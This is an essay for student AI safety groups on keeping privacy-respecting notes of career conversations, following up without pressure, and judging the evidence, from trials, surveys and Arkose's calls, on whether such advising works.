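The student also has a right to a copy of the information the group holds about her, normally within a month. This can include committee members' messages about her as well as her database entry. She can ask the group to correct or delete this information, although the law allows some exceptions. An organiser should therefore write every note assuming that she will read it.

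Parliament amended these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and all its data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Three changes matter to student groups:

| Subject | Position in the UK now |
|---|---|
| Requests to see a file | The group need only make reasonable and proportionate searches, and can pause the clock if it needs more information from the person asking |
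| Complaints | The group must make it easy to complain, acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay |
| Promotional emails | A charity can email people who have supported or shown interest in its work, unless they object |

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a summary by the British government, describes the rule on pausing the clock. To use the email rule, a charity must have got the address directly from the person, as Ashfords' *Key changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act* explains. Mondaq's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* adds that the charity must offer a way to opt out when it collects the address and in every later message. A society that isn't a charity can't use this rule. An invitation to a reading course probably counts as promotional, so such a society should get the student's agreement before sending her one, but it can send the article she asked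 for.

The 2025 Act doesn't apply in the EU. A group in Berlin or Paris follows the EU regulation, which has much the same rules on telling people about the notes kept on them, protecting information about their beliefs and health, and letting them see their files.

The United States has no equivalent general law. It relies on state laws, many of which exempt non-profits or small organisations, and on federal laws for particular sectors. 80,000 Hours warns in its privacy notice that information it sends to countries such as the United States may have less legal protection there, and says it uses approved contracts to compensate. American rules are generally looser, but recording is an exception. California, for example, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. An American student group may have no legal duty to show a student her file, but it can still promise to.

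### One conversation written up twice

Suppose the organiser writes this in the committee's database after the 45-minute conversation:

"Second-year computer scientist, very bright. Worried about floods at home, so probably open to longtermism. Insecure about her maths and responds well to praise. Short of money for rent, which is why she's tempted by trading. Seemed low. Friends with Priya, who could bring her along to things. About 60% of the way there. Push again before she accepts the internship."

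Nearly every sentence in the notes would embarrass the organiser if the student asked for a copy. "Seemed low" is a guess about the student's health, and the remark about longtermism is a wrong guess about her beliefs. She mentioned her insecurity and her need for money in order to get advice, but the organiser recorded them as ways to influence her. Priya has an entry in someone else's file without knowing it. The percentage measures how close the student is to "converting".

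The organiser could write this instead:

"She is a second-year computer science student. We talked on 19 October, and she agreed to my keeping this note. She is choosing between a summer internship, a doctorate and climate work. I promised her a former intern's name, an introduction to a climate researcher and one article on AI safety. She asked me to check on 9 November whether the firm had given her more time. I won't send her any invitations for now. I will delete this note on 31 January."

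This is shorter and more useful, because a colleague who took over the next day would know what to send her and when. It leaves out her rent, which the organiser needed to know only during the conversation.

The organiser can ask for the other person's consent to keep notes at the end of the conversation, when she knows what she has said: "Can I keep a note of what you're choosing between and what I've promised to send? The four of us on the committee can read it, we won't pass it on, and I'll delete it on 31 January. If you'd rather I didn't, I'll still send you everything."

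EA London's habit of emailing the notes to the student makes them easier to check. If the organiser pastes the same text into the email and the database, the student can correct it, and the organiser will be less tempted to record how well the student responds to praise. This works only if the organiser doesn't keep a second, private set of notes.

80,000 Hours doesn't give a deletion date and says it keeps information for as long as its purposes require, which is hard for an advisee to predict. A student group can choose a date soon after the last promised contact and put it in the committee's calendar, since the date works only if somebody acts on it. When a new committee takes over, the old one can delete expired entries and remove departing members' access.

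Security is another reason to record little. *IT Security and Data Privacy Specialist*, a 2025 job advertisement from 80,000 Hours, said that privacy breaches could "seriously damage trust" in the organisation, and offered roughly £55,000 to £80,000 for someone to help prevent them. A student group can't afford such a specialist, and somebody will eventually share the spreadsheet with the wrong person.

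### The first message and the check-in

The organiser should send what they promised within a day or two, because the student has to decide by the end of the following week. One email can contain the intern's name, the introduction, the article and the note. If the organiser hasn't found a climate researcher yet, they should say so. They shouldn't add three more articles and an invitation to Saturday's workshop, because the student would then have to search through the group's requests to find the help she asked for.

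After that, one check-in is usually enough, on a date and subject the student chooses. For example, she might want someone to ask whether she has contacted last year's interns, because she tends to put off such messages. If she doesn't want a check-in, the organiser can just tell her how to get in touch.

Thomas's group framed its books as loans, partly because this gave organisers "a nice opportunity to follow up" after a couple of months, although they didn't much care about getting the books back. But a student may take the message as a reminder about an overdue book and feel guilty that she hasn't read it. The organiser could instead say, "Keep it as long as you like. Shall I ask you in January what you thought?"

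The messages EA London sent three and twelve months after its meetings mostly helped the group learn whether the meetings had worked. A group that wants to send similar messages should tell the student during the conversation, keep the student's address only for that purpose, and leave invitations out of the messages. It also needs to set a later deletion date for the address, which it can keep after deleting the rest of the note.

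### When a reminder becomes pursuit

On 9 November the organiser might write, "You asked me to follow up on whether the firm gave you the extra fortnight. No need to reply if it's sorted." The student chose the subject and the date, and the reminder is useful to her even if she never works on AI.

Another organiser might write, "Haven't heard from you! We're having a dinner on Thursday and I've told everyone about you." When she doesn't answer, they try a different app, then ask Priya to mention the dinner to her. Each message is friendly, but the organiser treats her silence as a reason to try another way to reach her, and she now has to disappoint a group of strangers or avoid Priya.

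An organiser unsure which kind of message they are writing can ask whether they would still send it if the student had said she wasn't interested in AI safety. They would send the reminder about the extra fortnight, but probably not the message about the dinner.

Contact databases can unintentionally encourage a committee to keep pursuing people. If every entry has a box for the next step, an empty box looks like unfinished work, and some programs send reminders when a step is overdue. EA London's stages came to an end because they tracked a meeting, but a committee that tracks each person's commitment will always have another stage to move them to. It can avoid this by including "none" among the possible next steps and treating it as a good result.

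The organiser should stop following up when the student says no, when she has answered the agreed check-in, or when she hasn't replied to it. If she asked for something with a real deadline, such as a fellowship closing on Friday, they might write once more in case she missed the first message. She can get back in touch later, and will find that easier if she hasn't left several messages unanswered.

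If the group deletes everything about someone who has asked not to hear from it, next year's committee may find her address on an old sign-up sheet and write to her again. To prevent this, the group can keep a separate list containing only the email addresses of people it has agreed not to contact, and check it before sending invitations. It should tell her that her address is on the list, and why.

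## Measuring whether the conversations help

Suppose that a year after the conversation, the student from the fair starts a fellowship in AI safety, and the organiser counts her as a success. But her lecturer had mentioned the same fellowship, so she might have applied without the conversation. She might also have done more good in the climate job she gave up for it.

The counterfactual effect of a conversation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose an organiser tells a student about a fellowship. If she would have heard about it from her lecturer a month later, the conversation saved her a month. If she would otherwise have found work that suited her better, the conversation may have harmed her. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the best substitute is to take a group of people who all want a conversation, randomly choose half of them to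 have one, and compare the two halves later.

### A trial with people who want to help animals

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving animals' lives, published a trial of this kind in 2021. Its calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours and local EA groups. The charity randomly picked 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a call, and 62 of them had one. The other 66 got an apologetic email. The charity surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

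The study had four preregistered measures. The calls had no apparent effect on attitudes, such as which causes people thought most important. Career plans changed a little more among the people invited to a call, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The invited group scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on career-related behaviour, and 0.48 points higher on how much good they expected to do as a result of recent changes to their plans.

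The 0.48 is roughly what would result if a quarter of the invited group had moved up one step on the answer scale, for example from "no change" to "somewhat higher impact". The 1.05 is a sum of several outcomes. About one in ten more people in the invited group than in the control group had found a new role that they thought would let them do more for animals, and about one in ten more had substantially changed how much they donated or volunteered. The differences were similar for having several in-depth career conversations and for joining a directory of animal advocates.

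The new roles are the most impressive item, though one in ten of 68 people is only about seven. The last two items are weaker evidence, because the call was itself an in-depth career conversation and an adviser can get someone to join a directory just by mentioning it. Few of the individual differences were statistically significant.

A bigger problem is that more people in the control group than in the invited group failed to complete the surveys. This can make the calls look effective when they aren't. Suppose the calls do no good, and 20 out of 100 people in each group find a new role. Everyone in the invited group answers the survey. In the control group 40 people don't, including 14 with new roles who are busy and have lost interest in a charity that turned them down. The survey would then show new roles for 20% of the invited group but only 10% of the control group (6 of the 60 who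 answered). Dropout could also hide a real effect, if the people who stopped answering were mostly those who hadn't found a new role.

David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the study, thought the charity should have been more tentative for this reason. He recalled that the people who remained in the two groups had already differed in traits recorded before the trial began. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity ran further analyses of its own and felt somewhat reassured that the calls had caused the differences in outcomes.

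The trial was also small. If 10% of people would find a new role without a call and 20% with one, a trial of 134 people would fail to find a significant difference about six times in ten, even if everyone answered. So the nonsignificant result in the reanalysis is weak evidence that the calls don't work.

The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they had applied. This avoids the dropout problem and keeps participants from skewing the results with answers meant to please their adviser. The charity considered the results promising, but it takes judgement to decide whether one job is better for animals than another, and most people need longer than a year to act on a new plan. Reinstein suggested repeating the check later with an outside rater who didn't know which group each person had been in.

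### The comparison with an online course

Over roughly the same period, the charity also ran a trial of a nine-week online course. It invited 161 of the 321 applicants, and 42 of those invited finished everything. The course seemed to change career plans (a difference of 0.67 points), while the calls looked better on the other measures. But setting up and running the calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant, so the charity guessed that the course was slightly better value.

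Animal Advocacy Careers then paused its calls for a year, and later regretted this. In a 2024 review of its first five years, it called the trial "a mistake". The trial had taken a lot of work and six months to produce results, and half the applicants had gone without help. Above all, the staff felt it had made them too certain of the wrong conclusion. By 2024 they credited the calls with a major influence on seven career changes and a minor one on 19, compared with five and 36 for the course. They also thought the calls had led to more important jobs than the course had, including founders and senior leaders.

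The charity puts too much of the blame on the randomised part of the work. Each trial compared people who were offered a service with people who weren't, but nobody was randomly assigned to either a call or the course. Applicants for calls already knew much more about EA than applicants for the course. The conclusion that the course was better value came from comparing these two different groups and dividing by cost, which Reinstein had warned against at the time. The charity had guessed that the calls did slightly more per participant than the course.

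The later figures are also inconclusive. They rely on the charity's own judgement of how much it influenced each person, with no control group, and the estimated returns are nearly equal, at 14 to 1 for calls and 12 to 1 for the course. But the review is right that six months is too short, because many of the substantial career changes took more than one call and finding a job in the field can take years.

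In a comment on *Why you should apply for career advising*, the charity reported that its roughly 100 calls in 2024 had led to eight career changes that it knew of. That rate is close to the trial's one in ten, but the trial subtracted people who would have found new roles anyway, while the charity's count relies on its own impression of its part in the changes.

Some of this carries over to AI safety, because both fields have few specialist employers and draw on EA's habits of giving advice. The trial is some evidence that an hour's conversation can help people who already want to enter a field take steps towards it, and many of the people who call 80,000 Hours are in that position.

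The trial's participants were unlike the student from the fair. They had applied to an animal charity for career advice, so they already cared about animals and the adviser didn't need to win them over. The calls didn't change attitudes either. The trial therefore gives no reason to expect that one call with a student organiser would interest a climate enthusiast in AI. AI safety research also usually takes longer to train for, so a six-month trial would miss even more of the effect.

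### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

The next best evidence has no control group but an excellent response rate. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Although these were research interviews rather than career advice, Gates presented the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussed the researchers' objections, much as an organiser does in a one-on-one.

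Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of those who answered, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work.

A researcher who found the arguments weak and has dismissed them ever since could also report that the interview had a lasting effect. Beliefs about AI were also changing quickly for other reasons. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August, so someone who thought harder about AI that summer might have given too much credit to an interview in March. Asking a control group of similar researchers whether their views had changed would have shown how much change to expect without the interviews. The 15% figure for new actions at work is harder to attribute to other causes, because an action is more definite than a change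 of mind, but it still depends on people correctly identifying why they acted.

During the interviews, Gates also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything. Twenty-four said yes, and they were much more likely than the rest to report a lasting effect months later. None of the others reported doing anything new at work. An organiser could learn more by asking the same question at the end of a one-on-one than by asking whether the student enjoyed it.

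Enthusiasm was a poor predictor of who would later do something new at work. None of the people who did so had told Gates they would be interested in working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An organiser who follows up only with the keenest students may be choosing the wrong ones.

### Arkose's calls and what they cost

Gates went on to found Arkose, which held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed because it had run out of money. It found many of them by emailing people who had written conference papers. In an appeal for funds, Arkose said that 46% of the people it reached this way had known nothing about AI safety before their calls, as judged by its staff afterward.

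Each person got a feedback form straight after the call. About 52% filled it in, and 78% of those, or about 41% of everyone who had a call, said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. The true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%, depending on how the 48% who didn't respond would have answered.

The same arithmetic works for Gates's interviews, assuming that the published percentages refer to the 82 people who replied.

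| What people reported | People spoken to | Share who answered | Yes, among those who answered | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: a lasting effect on beliefs | 97 | 85% | 51% | 43–59% |
| Gates: something new at work | 97 | 85% | 15% | 13–28% |
| Arkose: faster involvement in AI safety | 311 | 52% | 78% | 41–89% |

Arkose's headline figure is much higher than either of Gates's, but far less certain. Results from other services have been even less certain. Effective Thesis, which coaches students on choosing research topics, surveyed 549 people who had used its services, and about 18% responded. Even if every respondent had praised it, the share of satisfied users among those surveyed could have been anywhere from about 18% to 100%.

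The true figure for Arkose is probably in the lower half of its range, since people who got nothing out of a call have less reason to fill in a form about it. But busy professors also ignore forms about calls they liked, so there is no good way to tell how low it is.

Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* explains that the form asked people to predict how much the call would change their involvement, minutes after they had talked to someone who hoped they would get involved. Most expected a modest change. Of the first 86 to answer, 61.6% predicted a gain of up to three months, 13.9% a gain of three to twelve months, and 3.5% a significant change of direction. A gain in months is also hard to interpret for newcomers, since someone who had never heard of AI safety wasn't already on the way into the field.

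In an earlier funding request, Arkose put its costs at around $1,000 a call. Dividing this by 41% gives about $2,400 for each person known to have said the call would speed them up. If the typical gain was two months, that is $1,200 for each month sooner that an experienced researcher starts. That would be very cheap if the prediction came true.

There is much less evidence about that. By the time of the funding request, Arkose had held 223 calls, at about $1,000 each, but had only 12 replies to the form it sent six months later. Five of the 12 had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research that they wouldn't otherwise have done. If those 12 people are typical, a quarter of calls lead to new research, at a cost of $4,000 per case. If none of the other callers did new research, the cost is about $74,000 per case. The second figure is too high, because many of the calls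 were too recent for a six-month reply, but a funder had little basis for choosing a number in between.

Arkose acknowledged that some people had found its calls "actively unhelpful", though it thought this was rare, and offered to share examples. Finding people for the calls may also have become harder. The share of researchers who responded to its emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. Arkose thought this was partly because it had contacted the most promising people first.

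Several funders told Arkose that it had come close to meeting their bar for funding, but they gave it very little feedback on why it fell short. Arkose guessed that they feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off AI safety. Arkose's closure therefore shows little about whether the calls worked. After the closure, 80,000 Hours hired Arkose's last director, Victoria Brook, to help measure the effects of 80,000 Hours' own programmes.

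### Ratings and the user survey at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours reports that advisees gave its calls an average usefulness rating between 5.88 and 6.03 out of 7 in every year from 2020 to 2024. Over those years the number of calls grew more than fourfold, and the organisation changed whom it accepted. The quality of the calls may have stayed almost constant, or people may tend to give about a six to a free hour with a friendly expert, whatever its quality.

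80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey is a broader source, and Arden Koehler summarised its results in her 2024 exchange with Joel Tan. Of 2,138 respondents, 1,021 said that 80,000 Hours had increased the good they did with their careers, and 26 said it had reduced it. The 26 mostly described feeling demoralised or ending up in work that didn't suit them.

These figures cover everything the organisation offers, including its website, podcast and job board, so they can't show what the calls achieved. The way staff recruited respondents also made positive responses more likely. 80,000 Hours reported that they promoted the survey in the newsletter and on the podcast, whose audiences presumably like the organisation. They emailed people who had said 80,000 Hours helped them get a particular job, and team leads wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. But they also emailed all their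 advisees and some rejected applicants, who had more reason than most to feel demoralised.

Even so, the newsletter had about 279,000 subscribers by the end of 2022, so the survey reached only a small part of the audience. People who left the movement feeling worse about themselves probably no longer read the newsletter and, like those who walk out of introductory talks, rarely explain why they left. The ratio of 39 helped to one harmed is therefore too favorable. It also counts a slight benefit and a wrecked career equally.

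Still, the 26 people's accounts are useful because they describe what to look for. A service could ask every advisee six months after the call whether it left her discouraged or pointed her to work that suited her badly, and then read the answers of everyone who says yes.

### Why a good rating doesn't show a benefit

An advisee who rates a call right afterwards can judge whether the adviser listened, knew the field and was kind, but not whether the advice was right, because she hasn't followed it yet.

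A service that rewards its advisers for ratings will gradually teach them to tell students what they want to hear. An organiser who tells the student that she would be brilliant at alignment research might leave her happy and get a seven, while one who gives her the acceptance rates and suggests finishing her degree first might get a four. Two years later, she may be very grateful to the second organiser.

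Low ratings are more informative. A student who felt lectured or rushed knows it at once, and an adviser who gets several such ratings in a month should change something. The number of calls is an even weaker measure than satisfaction, since an adviser can increase it by giving less time to each person. In its update for the end of 2025, the result 80,000 Hours reported for its advisers was that all four had met their targets for calls.

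### Points for career changes

80,000 Hours has tried harder than most organisations to measure what happens after people leave. In its notes for 2018, it described a points system for people who said they had changed their plans because of the organisation and expected to do more good as a result. Staff put each change into a category worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much it increased the person's impact, then added up the points. Changes could also receive negative points.

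In measuring its impact, 80,000 Hours considered what people would have done without its help. Caleb W, an adviser in the New Zealand government, was already committed to reducing existential risk when he applied for a call. 80,000 Hours mostly helped him look into policy careers abroad, and he went on to a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington. He estimated a less than 50% chance that he would have been there without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise he would probably have been taking a less prestigious degree at home or still working for the government, with the same long-term aim. So the organisation could fairly claim some credit for the degree, but hardly any for bringing him into the field.

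People can only guess at such probabilities, and the total depends on how a service adds them up. In the user survey, 266 people thought there was more than a 30% chance that 80,000 Hours had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. The organisation would have caused about 80 of those changes if every estimate was just above 30%, and all 266 if everyone was certain.

Several groups may also claim the same person. In an example from the 2018 notes, one group spends 49 hours helping Sally change career and another spends one hour, and she would not have changed without both. Each group can truthfully claim the whole change, so a funder who adds up their reports will count Sally twice. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither can claim the change, and the funder will not count her at all. The staff knew of this problem but hadn't found a better way to share the credit.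 The problem is common in AI safety, where a student may talk to an organiser, take a BlueDot course, have a call with 80,000 Hours and then join MATS.

The points also depend on what the organisation considers a good career. In 2018, a typical 100-point change was becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A critic who thinks that jobs at AI companies make a catastrophe more likely would give the OpenAI job a negative score, and counting how many people took such jobs can't settle that disagreement. Tan made a similar point about the measure that 80,000 Hours was using by 2024, arguing that the estimated benefit could be zero or well below zero depending on what a funder believes about AI.

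Asking experts doesn't fully solve this problem. To score someone who had moved into AI safety research, the staff would ask a couple of researchers in the field to estimate that person's potential. Those researchers could judge her talent, but they had already decided that the field was worth joining, so they weren't neutral about whether her move was worthwhile.

The number of people entering AI safety can fall because the advice has improved. In 2018 the organisation raised its standard for recommending technical AI research, and fewer people moved into it. That drop was a good result if the people it stopped encouraging would have struggled in that work. A student group that judges its organisers by how many members enter AI safety would count such a drop against them.

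### Designing a better test

A larger trial could avoid most of these problems. 80,000 Hours is well placed to run one because it already turns away most of its applicants. It could tell people about the trial when they apply, select 400 who fall close to its bar, and offer a randomly chosen half of them a call. Two hundred calls is about 15% of the number it held in 2024. The total number of calls needn't fall, which would largely answer the objection that a trial denies people help.

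A trial would need roughly 400 borderline applicants. If 10% of those without a call entered AI safety within two years and 20% of those with one did, a trial of that size would detect the difference about four times in five. It would measure only how much calls help borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants might gain more or less. The result would still be useful, because borderline applicants are the ones the organisation has to decide about.

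Someone other than the advisers should collect the answers, because people who liked their adviser are more likely to reply to them. The trial's organisers could ask everyone at the start for permission to look up their careers later, and pay both groups equally for completing the surveys. Reinstein suggested fairly large rewards. At £50 each, a survey of 400 people would cost £20,000, a small sum for an organisation that spent more than $10 million in 2024.

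After two years, raters would read a short account of each person's work without knowing who had been offered a call. The panel should include someone who hires for AI safety, a machine learning researcher who doubts the case for it, and a careers professional with no stake in the question. They could score separately whether the person works in AI safety, how well the job uses their abilities, and how much good it seems to do. If the employer and the sceptic disagree about the last score, the report should give both of their scores, because an average would hide the disagreement.

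The trial also needs questions that make sense whatever someone chose:

| What to find out | A question to ask | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Knowing what you know now, would you make the same career decision again? | Everyone |
| Understanding | What is the best objection to working on AI safety, and roughly what share of applicants get into the programme you know best? | Everyone |
| Pressure | Could you have told the adviser you weren't interested without losing anything else? | People who had a call |
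| Purpose | What did you think the adviser wanted you to do, and when did you realise? | People who had a call |

If people who had calls enter AI safety more often but also regret their choices more often, the calls are good at recruiting and bad at advising. If people with and without calls enter the field equally often, but those who had calls understand it better and regret their choices less, the calls are doing what the invitation promised, though a funder who counts only recruits would see no effect.

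A trial can't easily detect displacement. If 400 people apply to the same few fellowships, someone who had a call may take a place that would have gone to someone who didn't. The calls would then seem to help even if the field gained nobody. The raters could reduce this problem by checking how many people in the trial had competed for the same places and giving those cases less weight. Headhunters at 80,000 Hours apply a related test to some of their results. They counted 15 hires in the first part of 2025 as probably due to their searches because the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route.

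A more serious objection is that the results could come too late. A trial that began in early 2027 would produce its main results in 2029 at the earliest, and by then AI may have changed the jobs people were preparing for. But the answers about pressure and understanding would be available within six months, and an adviser could act on them straight away.

A student group with four replies a term can't run such a trial alone, and may not want to turn anyone away. But many groups could run one together and give every student a conversation. They would randomly assign each student to either the usual format or one that gives equal attention to each of the student's options. The trial would show whether the more even-handed format reduces pressure and how many recruits the groups lose by using it, but not whether having a conversation is better than having none.

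A single organiser can at least write down, with the student's agreement, what the student was planning before the conversation and how sure she was. If she already intended to apply for an AI safety fellowship, the organiser shouldn't count her application as a result of the conversation. The plan is only a rough guide to what she would have done otherwise, since nineteen-year-olds often change their minds unprompted, but recording it at the time is better than asking her to recall it a year later.

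Anyone testing a service should also decide beforehand what result would make them change or stop it. Animal Advocacy Careers published predictions before its trial, and the results were worse than predicted. It then concluded that it hadn't thought enough about what the scores would mean, and that the results were still impressive.
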